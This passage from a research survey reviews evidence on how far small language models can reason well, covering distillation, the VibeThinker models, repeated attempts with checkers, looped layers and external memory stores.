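A month later, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) reported in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that models of up to about 3 billion parameters often learned more from simpler examples. They fine-tuned ten student models on solutions to problems from a set of 7,500 and averaged their scores on five mathematics tests. They compared long reasoning traces, which included checking and changes of approach, with short, direct solutions. They also compared solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with solutions from a 3-billion-parameter one.

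| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

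The evidence on trace length is stronger than the evidence on teacher size. For the 1.5-billion-parameter student, the small teacher's advantage is 0.8 points, and solving one more AIME problem would raise the average by almost that much. Long traces were less of a disadvantage for a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, so the difficulty may come partly from missing background knowledge. A mixture of one fifth long traces and four fifths short ones raised the 3-billion-parameter student's score to 45.9, better than either kind alone.

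The training set may have been too small. *Through the Valley* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of long DeepSeek-R1 traces used for training from 8,000 to 220,000. With 8,000, every family of models tested got worse, and a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that had started at 24% accuracy lost about three quarters of it. Larger models soon recovered. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters was well above its starting score after 16,000 traces, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version was slightly above its own after 32,000. But even after 220,000 traces, the Gemma model reached only 15%, and the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had fallen from 14% to 11%.

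Luo and colleagues think small models pick up the style of long reasoning before they learn to use it. Training on 8,000 traces raised the share of Qwen responses that included reflection from under 5% to about 75% and made the responses much longer. Each step is another chance to make a mistake. If every step is right 99% of the time and the model never corrects an error, a 50-step solution succeeds 61% of the time and a 300-step solution only 5%. On simple chains of arithmetic, a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 30% as its average answer grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens.

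These results make the failure at one billion parameters look more serious than the failure at 1.5 billion, but they don't establish a minimum size. The models came from different families and had already been post-trained, and further training can damage the results of post-training. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student was trained on nearly four times as many samples as the largest set used here, and started from a mathematics model.

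Research from 2026 partly overturns the earlier conclusion about strong teachers. Kajitsuka and colleagues reran the experiments of Li and colleagues with the original code and data, and found that distillation had made most students worse. The original comparison therefore mostly measured which examples did less damage. It also included only problems that both teachers solved, which removed one of the main benefits of a strong teacher.

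They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far better than the students, and used every correct solution from each teacher. Long traces did better than in the original experiments. Stronger teachers also tended to produce better students when the difference between the teachers was large, mostly because they solved more problems and so supplied more examples. Only two of the ten tasks on which distillation clearly helped in that comparison showed signs of a capacity gap. But when the team compared a 14-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter one, eight of 11 tasks did. Most of these results come from single runs on small test sets, and the pattern didn't hold up consistently when the team repeated four tasks with different random seeds.

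Other experiments find that a stronger teacher does not guarantee a better student. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), models with 235 and 671 billion parameters were often worse teachers than QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Training a three-billion-parameter student on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces often gave poor results. The study found no simple rule based on size or model family, and concluded that the traces have to suit the particular student. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (November 2026) still summarises the literature as showing that small students do better with short solutions.

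Even in on-policy distillation, where the student works from its own attempts, a larger teacher may not help a small student. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, tested all 25 pairings of five Qwen2.5 sizes on school and competition mathematics. The 14-billion-parameter student's score kept rising as its teacher grew, from 77.7% to 87.3%. The half-billion-parameter student peaked at 40.8% with a three-billion-parameter teacher and reached only 37.7% with the 14-billion-parameter one. Each pairing had only one run, so the small declines could be due to chance, but the lack of further gains is clear.

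In their fitted law, any teacher larger than the student counts as if it were the student's size, so a one-billion-parameter student would do about as well with a one-billion-parameter teacher as with one of 14 billion. When teacher and student were the same size, distillation ended within half a point of reinforcement learning applied directly to the student. So a larger teacher would add little to what a small model could learn on its own, at least on this kind of problem. DeepSeek found the opposite, but with a much larger student (32 billion parameters), a much stronger teacher and a different method.

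*Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) found a similar limit without the decline. A 1.7-billion-parameter student learned about as much from a 4-billion-parameter teacher as from a 14-billion-parameter one. The evidence that strong teachers harm small students is mixed, but there is better evidence that their benefit levels off. For Karpathy's plan, a better teacher may therefore need to write simpler lessons instead of only demonstrating its own reasoning.

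### Whether distillation explains why models have shrunk

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, the researcher Steven Byrnes hypothesizes that distillation is the main reason small models keep reaching scores that once required larger ones. He proposes this to explain an estimate that the computation needed to run a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year. As the largest models improve, he argues, so do the small models distilled from them. Byrnes says he isn't an expert on the subject.

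A commenter replied that distillation produces a large gain only once, when developers first adopt it, and that small models then improve in step with large ones. For example, the improvement from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash should roughly match the improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. If so, distillation isn't closing the gap between small and large models, and any further gain must come from better methods.

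Byrnes answered with a hypothetical case in which one developer distils an older Claude Opus model into 100 billion parameters and another distils a newer, better one into 40 billion. The two students might score the same, because the better teacher makes up for the smaller student. The size needed for a fixed score would then have fallen, even if distillation itself had not improved. The commenter accepted this for students of a fixed size, but questioned whether learning from synthetic reasoning traces should count as progress in data or in algorithms.

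The two arguments are largely compatible because they concern different gaps. Byrnes compares current small models with older large ones, while the commenter compares small and large models of the same date. If small models stayed a constant distance behind the frontier as it advanced, both arguments would hold. Small models would eventually match the original GPT-4, as the third reading of Karpathy's claim requires, but never the frontier models of their own time.

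Byrnes and the commenter differ more over what would happen if frontier models stopped growing, though neither spells this out. Byrnes's argument implies that the effect depends on whether those models also stopped improving. If they did, small models would learn what they could from the existing teachers and then stall, unless other methods improved. If better training kept improving teachers of the same size, their students could keep improving too. On the commenter's view, small models have already had the one-time gain from distillation, so they would continue to improve as fast as algorithms and training methods allowed.

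The experiments support Byrnes's argument more strongly for medium-sized models than for very small ones. DeepSeek taught a large model a new skill with reinforcement learning, and its students then learned part of that skill by imitation. But Bao and colleagues' smallest student stopped benefiting from larger teachers long before their largest student did. Most of these comparisons vary the teacher's size within one generation, whereas Byrnes's argument is about successive generations. A better test would be to train the same one-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of text from each new generation of teachers. If its scores kept rising, Byrnes's argument would hold even at that size.

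## Experiments with reasoning training and longer thinking

The strongest evidence for the claim comes from two small models that researchers at the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo trained to reason. On competition mathematics, VibeThinker-1.5B (November 2025) slightly outscored the original DeepSeek-R1, which has about 450 times as many parameters. VibeThinker-3B (June 2026) came close to models with up to a trillion parameters. Both started from pre-trained models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Post-training raised the smaller model's score on the 2025 AIME exam from 4.3% to 74.4%.

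### Training for variety before accuracy

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, divided the smaller model's post-training into two phases. In the first, they trained the model on written solutions so that it would learn many different ways to solve a problem. The Weibo team chose among saved versions of the model by pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of K attempts is right, instead of first-attempt accuracy, which developers usually use. They had a language model write test problems in algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, chose the version with the best pass@K in each subject, and averaged the weights of the four versions.

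The second phase was reinforcement learning, with several attempts at each problem. Training strengthens the attempts that did better than the group's average, so if every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, there is nothing to strengthen. The team therefore added a weight that favours problems the model solves about half the time. If $p$ is the share of correct attempts, the weight is

$$w = e^{-\lambda D}, \qquad D = p\,\ln\frac{p}{0.5} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{0.5}$$

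$D$ measures how far $p$ is from one half, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. For a problem the model solves in four of eight attempts, $D$ is zero and the weight is 1. For one it solves in seven of eight, $D$ is 0.490 − 0.173 = 0.316, so the weight is 0.73 if $\lambda$ is 1 and 0.28 if $\lambda$ is 4. The underlying method already gives the second problem about two thirds as much influence as the first, and with $\lambda = 1$ the new weight reduces this to about half as much.

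The two phases took about 3,900 GPU hours, which the team values at $7,800. That figure excludes the cost of pre-training the Qwen model.

*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the two phases for the larger model and added several stages. Stronger teacher models wrote multiple solutions to each problem, and the team discarded those with wrong answers or failing code. A second round of training used only problems that VibeThinker-1.5B got wrong at least three quarters of the time, and only solutions longer than 5,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning then covered mathematics, programming and science in turn, with room for 64,000 tokens. At the end of the mathematics stage, the team gave shorter correct answers higher rewards. For example, two correct attempts of 10,000 and 20,000 tokens would receive 1.2 and 0.8 instead of 1 each. Finally, the team trained a single model on the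 best solutions from all three subjects and used more reinforcement learning to make it follow instructions better.

Li and colleagues found that models of up to three billion parameters learn better from short solutions, which seems to contradict the success with long ones. But they trained their models on solutions to only 7,500 problems and used no reinforcement learning afterwards.

### Scores beside much larger models

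The table shows percentages from the two Weibo reports. HMMT is a student competition run by Harvard and MIT, IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OJBench is a set of hard programming problems.

| Test | VibeThinker-1.5B | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2, 671 billion | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | Gemini 3 Pro, size undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
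| AIME 2025 | 74.4 | 91.4 | 93.1 | 96.1 | 96.0 |
| AIME 2026 | | 94.3 | 94.2 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 50.4 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 95.4 | 97.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | | 76.4 | 78.3 | 81.8 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 51.1 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 87.4 |
| OJBench | | 38.6 | 48.4 | 54.7 | 58.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 46.7 | 70.2 | 82.4 | 87.6 | 91.9 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model is more relevant to Karpathy's claim, and its results are more modest. It beat the original DeepSeek-R1 on the AIME exams of 2024 (80.3 against 79.8) and 2025 (74.4 against 70.0) and on HMMT (50.4 against 41.7). It was ten points behind on an earlier version of LiveCodeBench and 25 points behind on GPQA Diamond. Still, the model DeepSeek had distilled from R1 using the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, scored only 28.9 on AIME 2024. Ten months later, better post-training had raised that score by 51 points with the same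 number of parameters.

The difference in scores between the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models can't be attributed to size, because the team also changed the base model and most of the training. The two LiveCodeBench scores may also be based on different problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was tested on 131 problems, while some developers use a set of 454 that usually gives higher scores.

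Xu and colleagues explain the results with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They argue that verifiable reasoning consists of a few reusable operations, such as searching, checking constraints and correcting errors, which can be compressed into a small core. They think broad knowledge takes more parameters because the model has to cover many facts and unusual situations. This hypothesis is very close to Karpathy's idea of a cognitive core. Xu and colleagues do not claim that a three-billion-parameter model could replace a large general-purpose one.

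### Contamination, noise and token counts

For the smaller model, Xu and colleagues removed training examples that shared a run of ten words with a test question. The larger model's data went through a similar filter. These filters catch copies but can miss reworded questions, and the 3B pipeline rewords existing problems to make new ones. Xu and colleagues also note that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B came out in September 2024, before the 2025 exams were written. The base model therefore can't have been trained on those exams, but post-training came later and could have included their questions.

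A test on recent LeetCode programming contests is more convincing. The team used eight contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, after training had ended, according to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*. Each contest had four problems, and the model made four separate attempts at each problem. It passed all of LeetCode's hidden tests on 123 of its 128 submissions, or 96.1%. GPT-5.2 scored 95.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 86.7% and GPT-5.3-Codex 100%.

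Memorised answers can't explain that result, although contest problems often call for familiar techniques. The contests are less useful for ranking models, because there were only 32 different problems and several models scored close to 100%. GLM-5, with 744 billion parameters, came last with 76.6%, even though it beats VibeThinker-3B by five points on LiveCodeBench. This odd result suggests that the settings for each model mattered, or that these problems were an unusual sample.

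The AIME scores have a similar weakness. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a related training method, warns that an AIME exam has only 30 questions, so each is worth more than three points, and that two runs of the same model can differ by as much as 15 points. The Weibo team averaged 64 runs, which removes most of the variation between runs, but 30 questions are still a small sample, so the difference between 94.3 and 94.2 on AIME 2026 does not show that either model is better.

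The same review notes that even random rewards can raise the scores of Qwen models, and recommends repeating experiments on another model family. The Weibo team used Qwen both times. This effect is unlikely to explain a rise from 4.3% to 74.4%, but the recipe may work less well with a different starting model.

Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, adds that the scores for rival models come from their own reports and public leaderboards rather than a common test procedure. Scores from different sources can differ widely. The VibeThinker-1.5B report gives DeepSeek's smallest student 15.9% on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek reported 33.8%. Raschka also notes that the team did not test each training stage separately, so the weighting formula's contribution is unknown. Neither his review nor The Decoder's article includes new test results, so LeetCode's hidden tests are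 the closest thing to an outside check.

Small reasoning models also write a lot. Xu and colleagues allowed the 1.5-billion-parameter model up to 40,000 tokens per answer and let VibeThinker-3B write up to its maximum length. They don't report average lengths, so we can't compare the computation per answer exactly. But DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so VibeThinker-3B could write roughly 12 times as many tokens before it used more computation.

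### Whether only knowledge falls short

VibeThinker-3B is 22 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on GPQA Diamond, a gap its developers attribute to missing knowledge. But it is also 20 points behind on OJBench, where a program checks every answer and obscure facts matter much less. On HMMT, it makes about four times as many errors as Gemini 3 Pro. The gap is smallest on tests where the best scores are near 100%, and tends to be wider where they are lower. This pattern is consistent with a limit on reasoning as well as on knowledge.

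GPQA Diamond is also a poor measure of how much knowledge fits in a small model. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, with only a third more parameters than VibeThinker-3B, scores six points higher on GPQA Diamond (76.2) but 15 points lower on HMMT, so some of VibeThinker's shortfall must come from what its team chose to train. Bojie Li's analysis also found that, at a fixed model size, GPQA Diamond scores have risen quickly while recall of rare facts has hardly changed.

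The results are therefore good evidence that three billion parameters are enough for a high standard of competition mathematics and programming, but weaker evidence that reasoning in general can be compressed into a small model, because every test above has short, well-defined problems. Raschka also reports, citing the model's documentation, that the team did not train the model to use tools, which a cognitive core must do, or to work as a programming agent.

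### Many attempts in place of parameters

A small model can also make up for its size by trying a problem many times. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A model that solves a problem only 1% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 512 attempts. It then has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. A majority vote will probably fail, because an answer that appears in only 1% of the attempts is unlikely to be the most common.

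In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used separate models, called process reward models, to score each step of a small model's solution. These scores can be used to rank finished solutions or to guide a search in which the small model proposes several next steps and continues only from the best. The team tried several search methods with process reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reported the best results for each small model.

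| Model and method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, one attempt | 26.0% | |
| Llama 3.2 1B, majority vote | 39.0% | |
| Llama 3.2 1B, search with a checker | 66.2% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, search with a budget of 512 | 72.2% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, search with a checker | 75.6% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, one attempt | 71.4% | 23.3% |

On MATH-500, the one-billion-parameter model beat the 405-billion-parameter one by less than a point. But on the harder AIME exam, it solved three of the 30 problems, while the large model solved seven.

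The one-billion-parameter model relied on a checker with at least 1.5 billion parameters, so the complete system had at least 2.5 billion. The checkers were also specialised in mathematics, and the large model had only one attempt at each problem. Search helps large models too, though by less. On MATH-500, it raised the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 from 83.8% in one attempt to 91.8%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version from 54.4% to 85.6%. The small version with search therefore scored just above the large version without it.

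Liu and colleagues calculate that the three-billion-parameter model's search took $3.07\times10^{17}$ operations, about 28% fewer than the large model's single attempts. This figure appears to count only the model that writes the answers. Including a seven-billion-parameter checker that read every token once would more than triple it, so the small system would need more computation than the large model, though still less memory.

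The quality of the checker limits how well the method works. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, search guided by some of the checkers did worse than a simple majority vote. One checker gave high scores to short solutions that were wrong. On AIME, more attempts made it much more likely that at least one answer was correct, but the checkers often failed to select the correct one, so the final scores improved much less.

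Snell, Lee and colleagues had earlier found another limit in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024). A small model with extra attempts could beat one 14 times larger for the same amount of computation, but only on problems that the small model already solved some of the time, because extra attempts cannot help when $p$ is zero.

VibeThinker-3B can check its own solutions. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, lists five important claims from each, and tries to refute them. Each solution's reliability score is the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power. A solution with all five claims intact scores 1 and a solution with four scores $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$, so one solution with no refuted claims counts slightly more than three with one refuted claim each. The method adds up the scores of the solutions that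 reach each answer and selects the answer with the highest total.

This raised the score on HMMT from 89.3 to 95.4, removing more than half of the errors. On GPQA Diamond, the score rose only from 70.2 to 72.9, removing about 9% of the errors. A model that lacks a fact can't reliably detect a mistake about it. The extra attempts and checks also reverse the smaller model's earlier advantage in computation. If answers are equally long, 32 attempts by a three-billion-parameter model take about 2.6 times as much computation as one attempt by a model with 37 billion active parameters, before counting the checks.

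Self-checking is riskier when a model keeps making the same mistake. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) studied this in models including two sizes of Qwen3, with reasoning switched on and off. As its title indicates, reasoning can make a model's errors cluster on the same wrong answer, and a vote among its attempts then doesn't reveal the error. An outside checker avoids this problem if it makes different mistakes. Good tests can do this for programmers, but most open-ended work has no such checker, so extra attempts are a much weaker substitute for size there.

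### Reusing the same layers

A network can also do more computation without writing more text. An ordinary language model passes each token through a stack of layers once, and every layer has its own weights. A looped model sends the result back through the same stack, so it gets the depth of a larger network without the extra parameters.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two looped models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and can run through them up to four times, which gives it as many steps of computation as a 96-layer network. After each pass, a small component estimates the probability that the model should stop. If that probability is 20% after the first pass and 50% after the second, the cumulative probability of having stopped is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 60\%$. If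 the developer sets the threshold for the cumulative probability at 50%, the model answers after two passes.

On most benchmarks, the 1.4-billion-parameter model matched ordinary models of about 4 billion, and a 2.6-billion-parameter version matched models of about 8 billion. Looping therefore helps about as much as doubling or tripling the parameter count, which is useful but far less than a factor of 1,000.

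The team also ran controlled experiments on what looping improves. Models stored about 2 bits of facts per parameter with or without looping, the same rate that Allen-Zhu and Li had measured. But the looped models were much better at combining facts, for example when the answer to one question was needed to answer the next. This is cleaner evidence than the VibeThinker scores that reasoning can improve separately from storage, because the number of weights and the amount of stored information stayed the same. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) reports that looping also helps with tasks that combine several tool calls, which a cognitive core would have to do constantly.

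Looping saves memory but not computation. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports that the larger Ouro model with four passes uses 6.75 times as much computation per token as Qwen3-1.7B and 2.63 times as much as Qwen3-4B. After further reinforcement learning, it solved 26.7% of AIME 2026, compared with 0% and 3.3% for the two Qwen models. But those baselines are very low, since the VibeThinker-3B report gives a score of 79.0% on the same exam for a version of Qwen3-4B trained for long reasoning. Reasoning training and longer thinking can matter much more than looping.

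### Longer problems and larger models

If reasoning could be fully compressed into a small model, that model should do as well as a large one on problems that require no outside knowledge. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four such tasks: adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets were properly nested, checking whether a string contained an even or odd number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. The lists and strings had 2 to 500 items, with 100 random examples of each length.

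Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with length. Leaving out small corrections at either end, the chance of solving a problem with $n$ items is

$$p(n) = e^{-n/\nu}$$

where a larger $\nu$ means that the model can handle longer problems. For addition, $\nu$ was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. One way to read these values is as an error rate per item, of about 3.8% for the small model and 0.3% for the large one.

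Across the five sizes, $\nu$ grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.85. Doubling a model's size therefore multiplied the length it could handle by about 1.6. Gains on the other three tasks were also less than proportional to size. Laber and colleagues present this as a sign of diminishing returns, and each extra parameter does add less than the one before. But if the addition trend held from one billion to one trillion parameters, far beyond the sizes tested, the larger model could still handle problems more than 100 times as long.

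The exponential also limits how far repeated attempts can replace size. These are the values it gives for addition:

| Numbers to add | 1.5 billion, success rate | 1.5 billion, average attempts per success | 70 billion, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 7 | 87% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 44 | 76% |
| 200 | 0.05% | about 2,000 | 58% |
| 500 | almost zero | about 170 million | 25% |

If a checker caught every faulty step and the small model redid it, an error rate of 3.8% per step would add only about 4% to the model's work, however long the problem. This may be why Liu and colleagues found that small models did better when a checker guided each step, while large models did better when it only ranked finished solutions.

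The number of tokens in correct answers grew with the size of the problem but showed no consistent relation to the size of the model. A small model that can solve a problem should therefore need much less computation to do so, since it uses less computation per token.

These results come from one family of models that DeepSeek trained in January 2025, and the largest started from Llama instead of Qwen. The smallest is the student that VibeThinker-1.5B later beat by 51 points on AIME 2024, so better training might considerably lower the small model's error rate. It might do the same for the larger models, but nobody has yet repeated the length test on models of several sizes that all had VibeThinker's training.

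## Experiments that store facts outside the model

A cognitive core has to reason well while most of its facts are stored outside the model. That works only if reasoning can be separated from knowledge, and two of the idea's critics doubt that it can.

Goedecke argues that people learn a technique from concrete examples and can apply it more generally only after using it many times. If models learn the same way, removing the examples might remove the technique too. He also cites research by Anthropic in which larger models had broader concepts. A question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large one also had patterns for "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning depends on such abstractions, and they require many parameters, a small core will reason poorly however much it can look up. Mowshowitz similarly thinks that a version of himself who was just as clever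 but knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb", and gives young people as an example.

Karpathy partly agrees, since his core would keep a basic curriculum and lack only "esoteric knowledge". So the disagreement is mostly about how much knowledge reasoning needs, and whether that knowledge is common enough to fit in a small network.

### Knowing what to search for

Suppose a patient asks a small model which of two operations has the better record at a hospital. The hospital has published these (invented) results:

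| | Mild cases | Severe cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation A | 95 of 100 succeeded | 630 of 900 | 725 of 1,000 |
| Operation B | 810 of 900 succeeded | 60 of 100 | 870 of 1,000 |

The overall success rates, 72.5% for operation A and 87% for operation B, are easy to find, so a model that looks up only what the question mentions will recommend B. But A did better in both mild cases (95% against 90%) and severe ones (70% against 60%). Its overall rate is lower only because surgeons used it mostly on severe cases. The breakdown by severity might be on the next page of the same report, but a model would look for it only if it had already learned that surgeons often choose different operations for sicker patients, and that this can reverse a comparison.

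Many textbooks cover this knowledge, so Karpathy's basic curriculum could include it. The objection is stronger when the missing clue is obscure, such as the name of a rare disease that a doctor has to think of before she can check whether it fits. Search engines weaken the objection somewhat, because they can match a description of the symptoms to a page that names the disease. They are less help to the patient choosing an operation, because nothing in the question suggests that anything is missing.

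### Searching for text at answer time

The simplest way to store facts outside the model is retrieval, in which a search program finds passages that resemble the question and puts them in the model's context. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They tested the models on nine sets of questions, with and without the five best-matching passages from a separate collection.

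The main measure was the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer. By this measure, a collection with only one token of text per parameter produced a median of 91% of the largest gain. For a one-billion-parameter model, that is a billion tokens, or roughly 4 GB of text. But the collections were random samples of web pages, and even the largest had only about 20 billion tokens. The gain may have levelled off because extra random pages seldom contained the fact needed to answer a question.

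Adding passages from a model's training data to its context still gave 72 to 92% of the benefit of adding new passages. This fits Karpathy's comparison of the weights to a "hazy recollection" and the context to working memory.

The results by model size are less encouraging for a small core. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer most in the smaller models, but on most of the multiple-choice tests it raised accuracy most in the larger, better-trained ones. Both can be true because the right answer can become much more likely without becoming the model's top choice. If a passage raises a small model's probability for the right answer from 1% to 5%, and for a wrong answer from 4% to 8%, the model still chooses the wrong one. Using supplied text is therefore partly a skill that improves with size, at least up to three billion parameters. These models had no post-training, which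 might make a small model better at using passages.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave 31 models text that contradicted well-known facts, and found that larger models were more likely to answer from memory. This may be an advantage for small models, because a core that relies on lookup should answer from the text it is given. But some of the small models followed the text because they did not know the facts. Without any text, GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of a single book in the test. Across all six kinds of fact, recall rose from 28% for the Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters to 64% for the one with 14 billion.

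### Training a model not to memorise

Retrieval doesn't change a model's weights, which still contain whatever it memorised in training. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep specific facts out of the weights from the start. They used a language model to mark such facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and copy them into a database. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, for example, it would insert a query for his birth date just before the date. They then trained a new model to predict the query and the rest of the sentence, but not the date. When the finished model writes a query, a program fetches the answer from the database and adds it to the text.

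The database holds 54.6 million facts, more than three times as many as a one-billion-parameter model could memorise at the rate Lu and colleagues measured. With access to it, a 382-million-parameter model wrote much more accurate short biographies than an ordinary model trained on the same text. The test's reference source supported 31.9% of the statements written with the database, against 14.0% for the ordinary model and 34.0% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The gain was smaller on a test of completing factual statements, where the score rose from 52.0% to 58.1%. Zhao and colleagues say the comparison with Llama isn't entirely fair, because they trained their own models only on Wikipedia.

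On five tests of language understanding, the model did about as well as the ordinary one. This is some evidence against Goedecke's objection, since training never rewarded the model for storing those facts. But the model could still read the facts, and the tests didn't require long chains of reasoning, where the objection is most plausible.

The model also has to identify which facts to look up. Each query must name a subject and a relation, such as "Napoleon, birth date", and a request for a biography already supplies the subject. In the hospital example, the model could look up the success rate of operation A and retrieve 72.5%, but nothing in the question indicates that it should look up severe cases. Zhao and colleagues say that questions requiring several connected facts are outside the scope of their method, and that ordinary retrieval suits such questions better.

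### Memories attached to a small network

A model can also draw on stored knowledge without writing a query. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at Apple that adds weights to a small network according to the topic of the question. The Apple team sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated the process. Each group has its own block of weights, which trains only on documents in that group, so text about other subjects can't overwrite it. For each question, a program finds the matching groups and attaches their blocks to the network.

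The largest version has a core network of 1.4 billion parameters and a memory bank of 21.1 billion. It uses 153 million of the bank's parameters, or 0.7%, for any one question. It scored 54.9% on seven tests that the team chose to measure specific knowledge, compared with 51.3% when the same network used a general-purpose block of equal size. The effect on rare facts was much larger. For the elements that appear least often in the training text, an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the correct atomic number 17% of the time, compared with 83% for the version with memories.

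The bank of 21.1 billion weights raised the score on the seven tests by 3.6 points. With general-purpose blocks, the score rose by 9.5 points between the 410-million- and 1.4-billion-parameter networks. At that rate, making the core about 1.6 times larger would have raised the score as much as the bank did. The gain is small for a bank of this size, and one reason may be that several of the tests depend more on common sense than on rare facts.

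The memories also did better than retrieval. Retrieving passages from Wikipedia raised the 1.4-billion-parameter model's score from 46.9% to 49.2% in a slightly different test setup, while the version with memories reached 52.4%. But that version had trained on twice as many tokens, which accounts for part of its lead. For the 410-million-parameter model, combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

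In the hospital example, the blocks for medicine might supply the knowledge that surgeons treat severe cases differently, even though it isn't in the question. That would be an advantage over a database query. Pouransari and colleagues haven't tested anything like this, and they leave improvements in reasoning to future work.

The Chinese company DeepSeek developed Engram, a lookup that works on phrases instead of topics, described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's example, one ordinary model processed the name "Diana, Princess of Wales", and its internal state at "Wales" first represented a country, then a royal title, and only at the sixth layer the person. Engram uses the last two or three tokens to find an entry in a very large table, so the network can recognise a familiar phrase without building it up over several layers.

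The same phrase can mean different things, so a gate decides how much of the entry to use:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{h \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $h$ is a list of $d$ numbers that represents the text so far, $k$ is a list of the same length calculated from the table entry, and $\sigma$ converts the expression in brackets to a number between 0 and 1. The gate lets through 95% of the entry if that expression is 3, and 5% if it is −3.

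Cheng and colleagues compared a standard mixture-of-experts model with one with fewer experts and a table of 5.7 billion parameters. Both had 26.7 billion parameters in total, used 3.8 billion for each token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. A third model had a larger table and 39.5 billion parameters in total.

| Test | No table | 5.7-billion table | 18.5-billion table |
|---|---|---|---|
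| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts about named subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (mixed exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

The first table helped more with reasoning puzzles than with trivia. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the early layers no longer have to reconstruct familiar phrases. The internal state at the fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled the state at about the twelfth layer of the standard model, so the Engram model had more layers left for other work. This supports Karpathy's view that memory work takes up capacity a network could use for thinking. The result doesn't show that the network could think as well with less knowledge, because it could still use the table at every token.

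To see what the table stored, the team switched it off in the finished model. Scores on factual tests fell to between 29 and 44% of their previous level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81 to 93% of theirs. The model had never trained without its table, so the sudden change may have caused some of the drop. For the same reason, the team didn't rely on the reasoning scores from this experiment, which would have been the most useful for this report.

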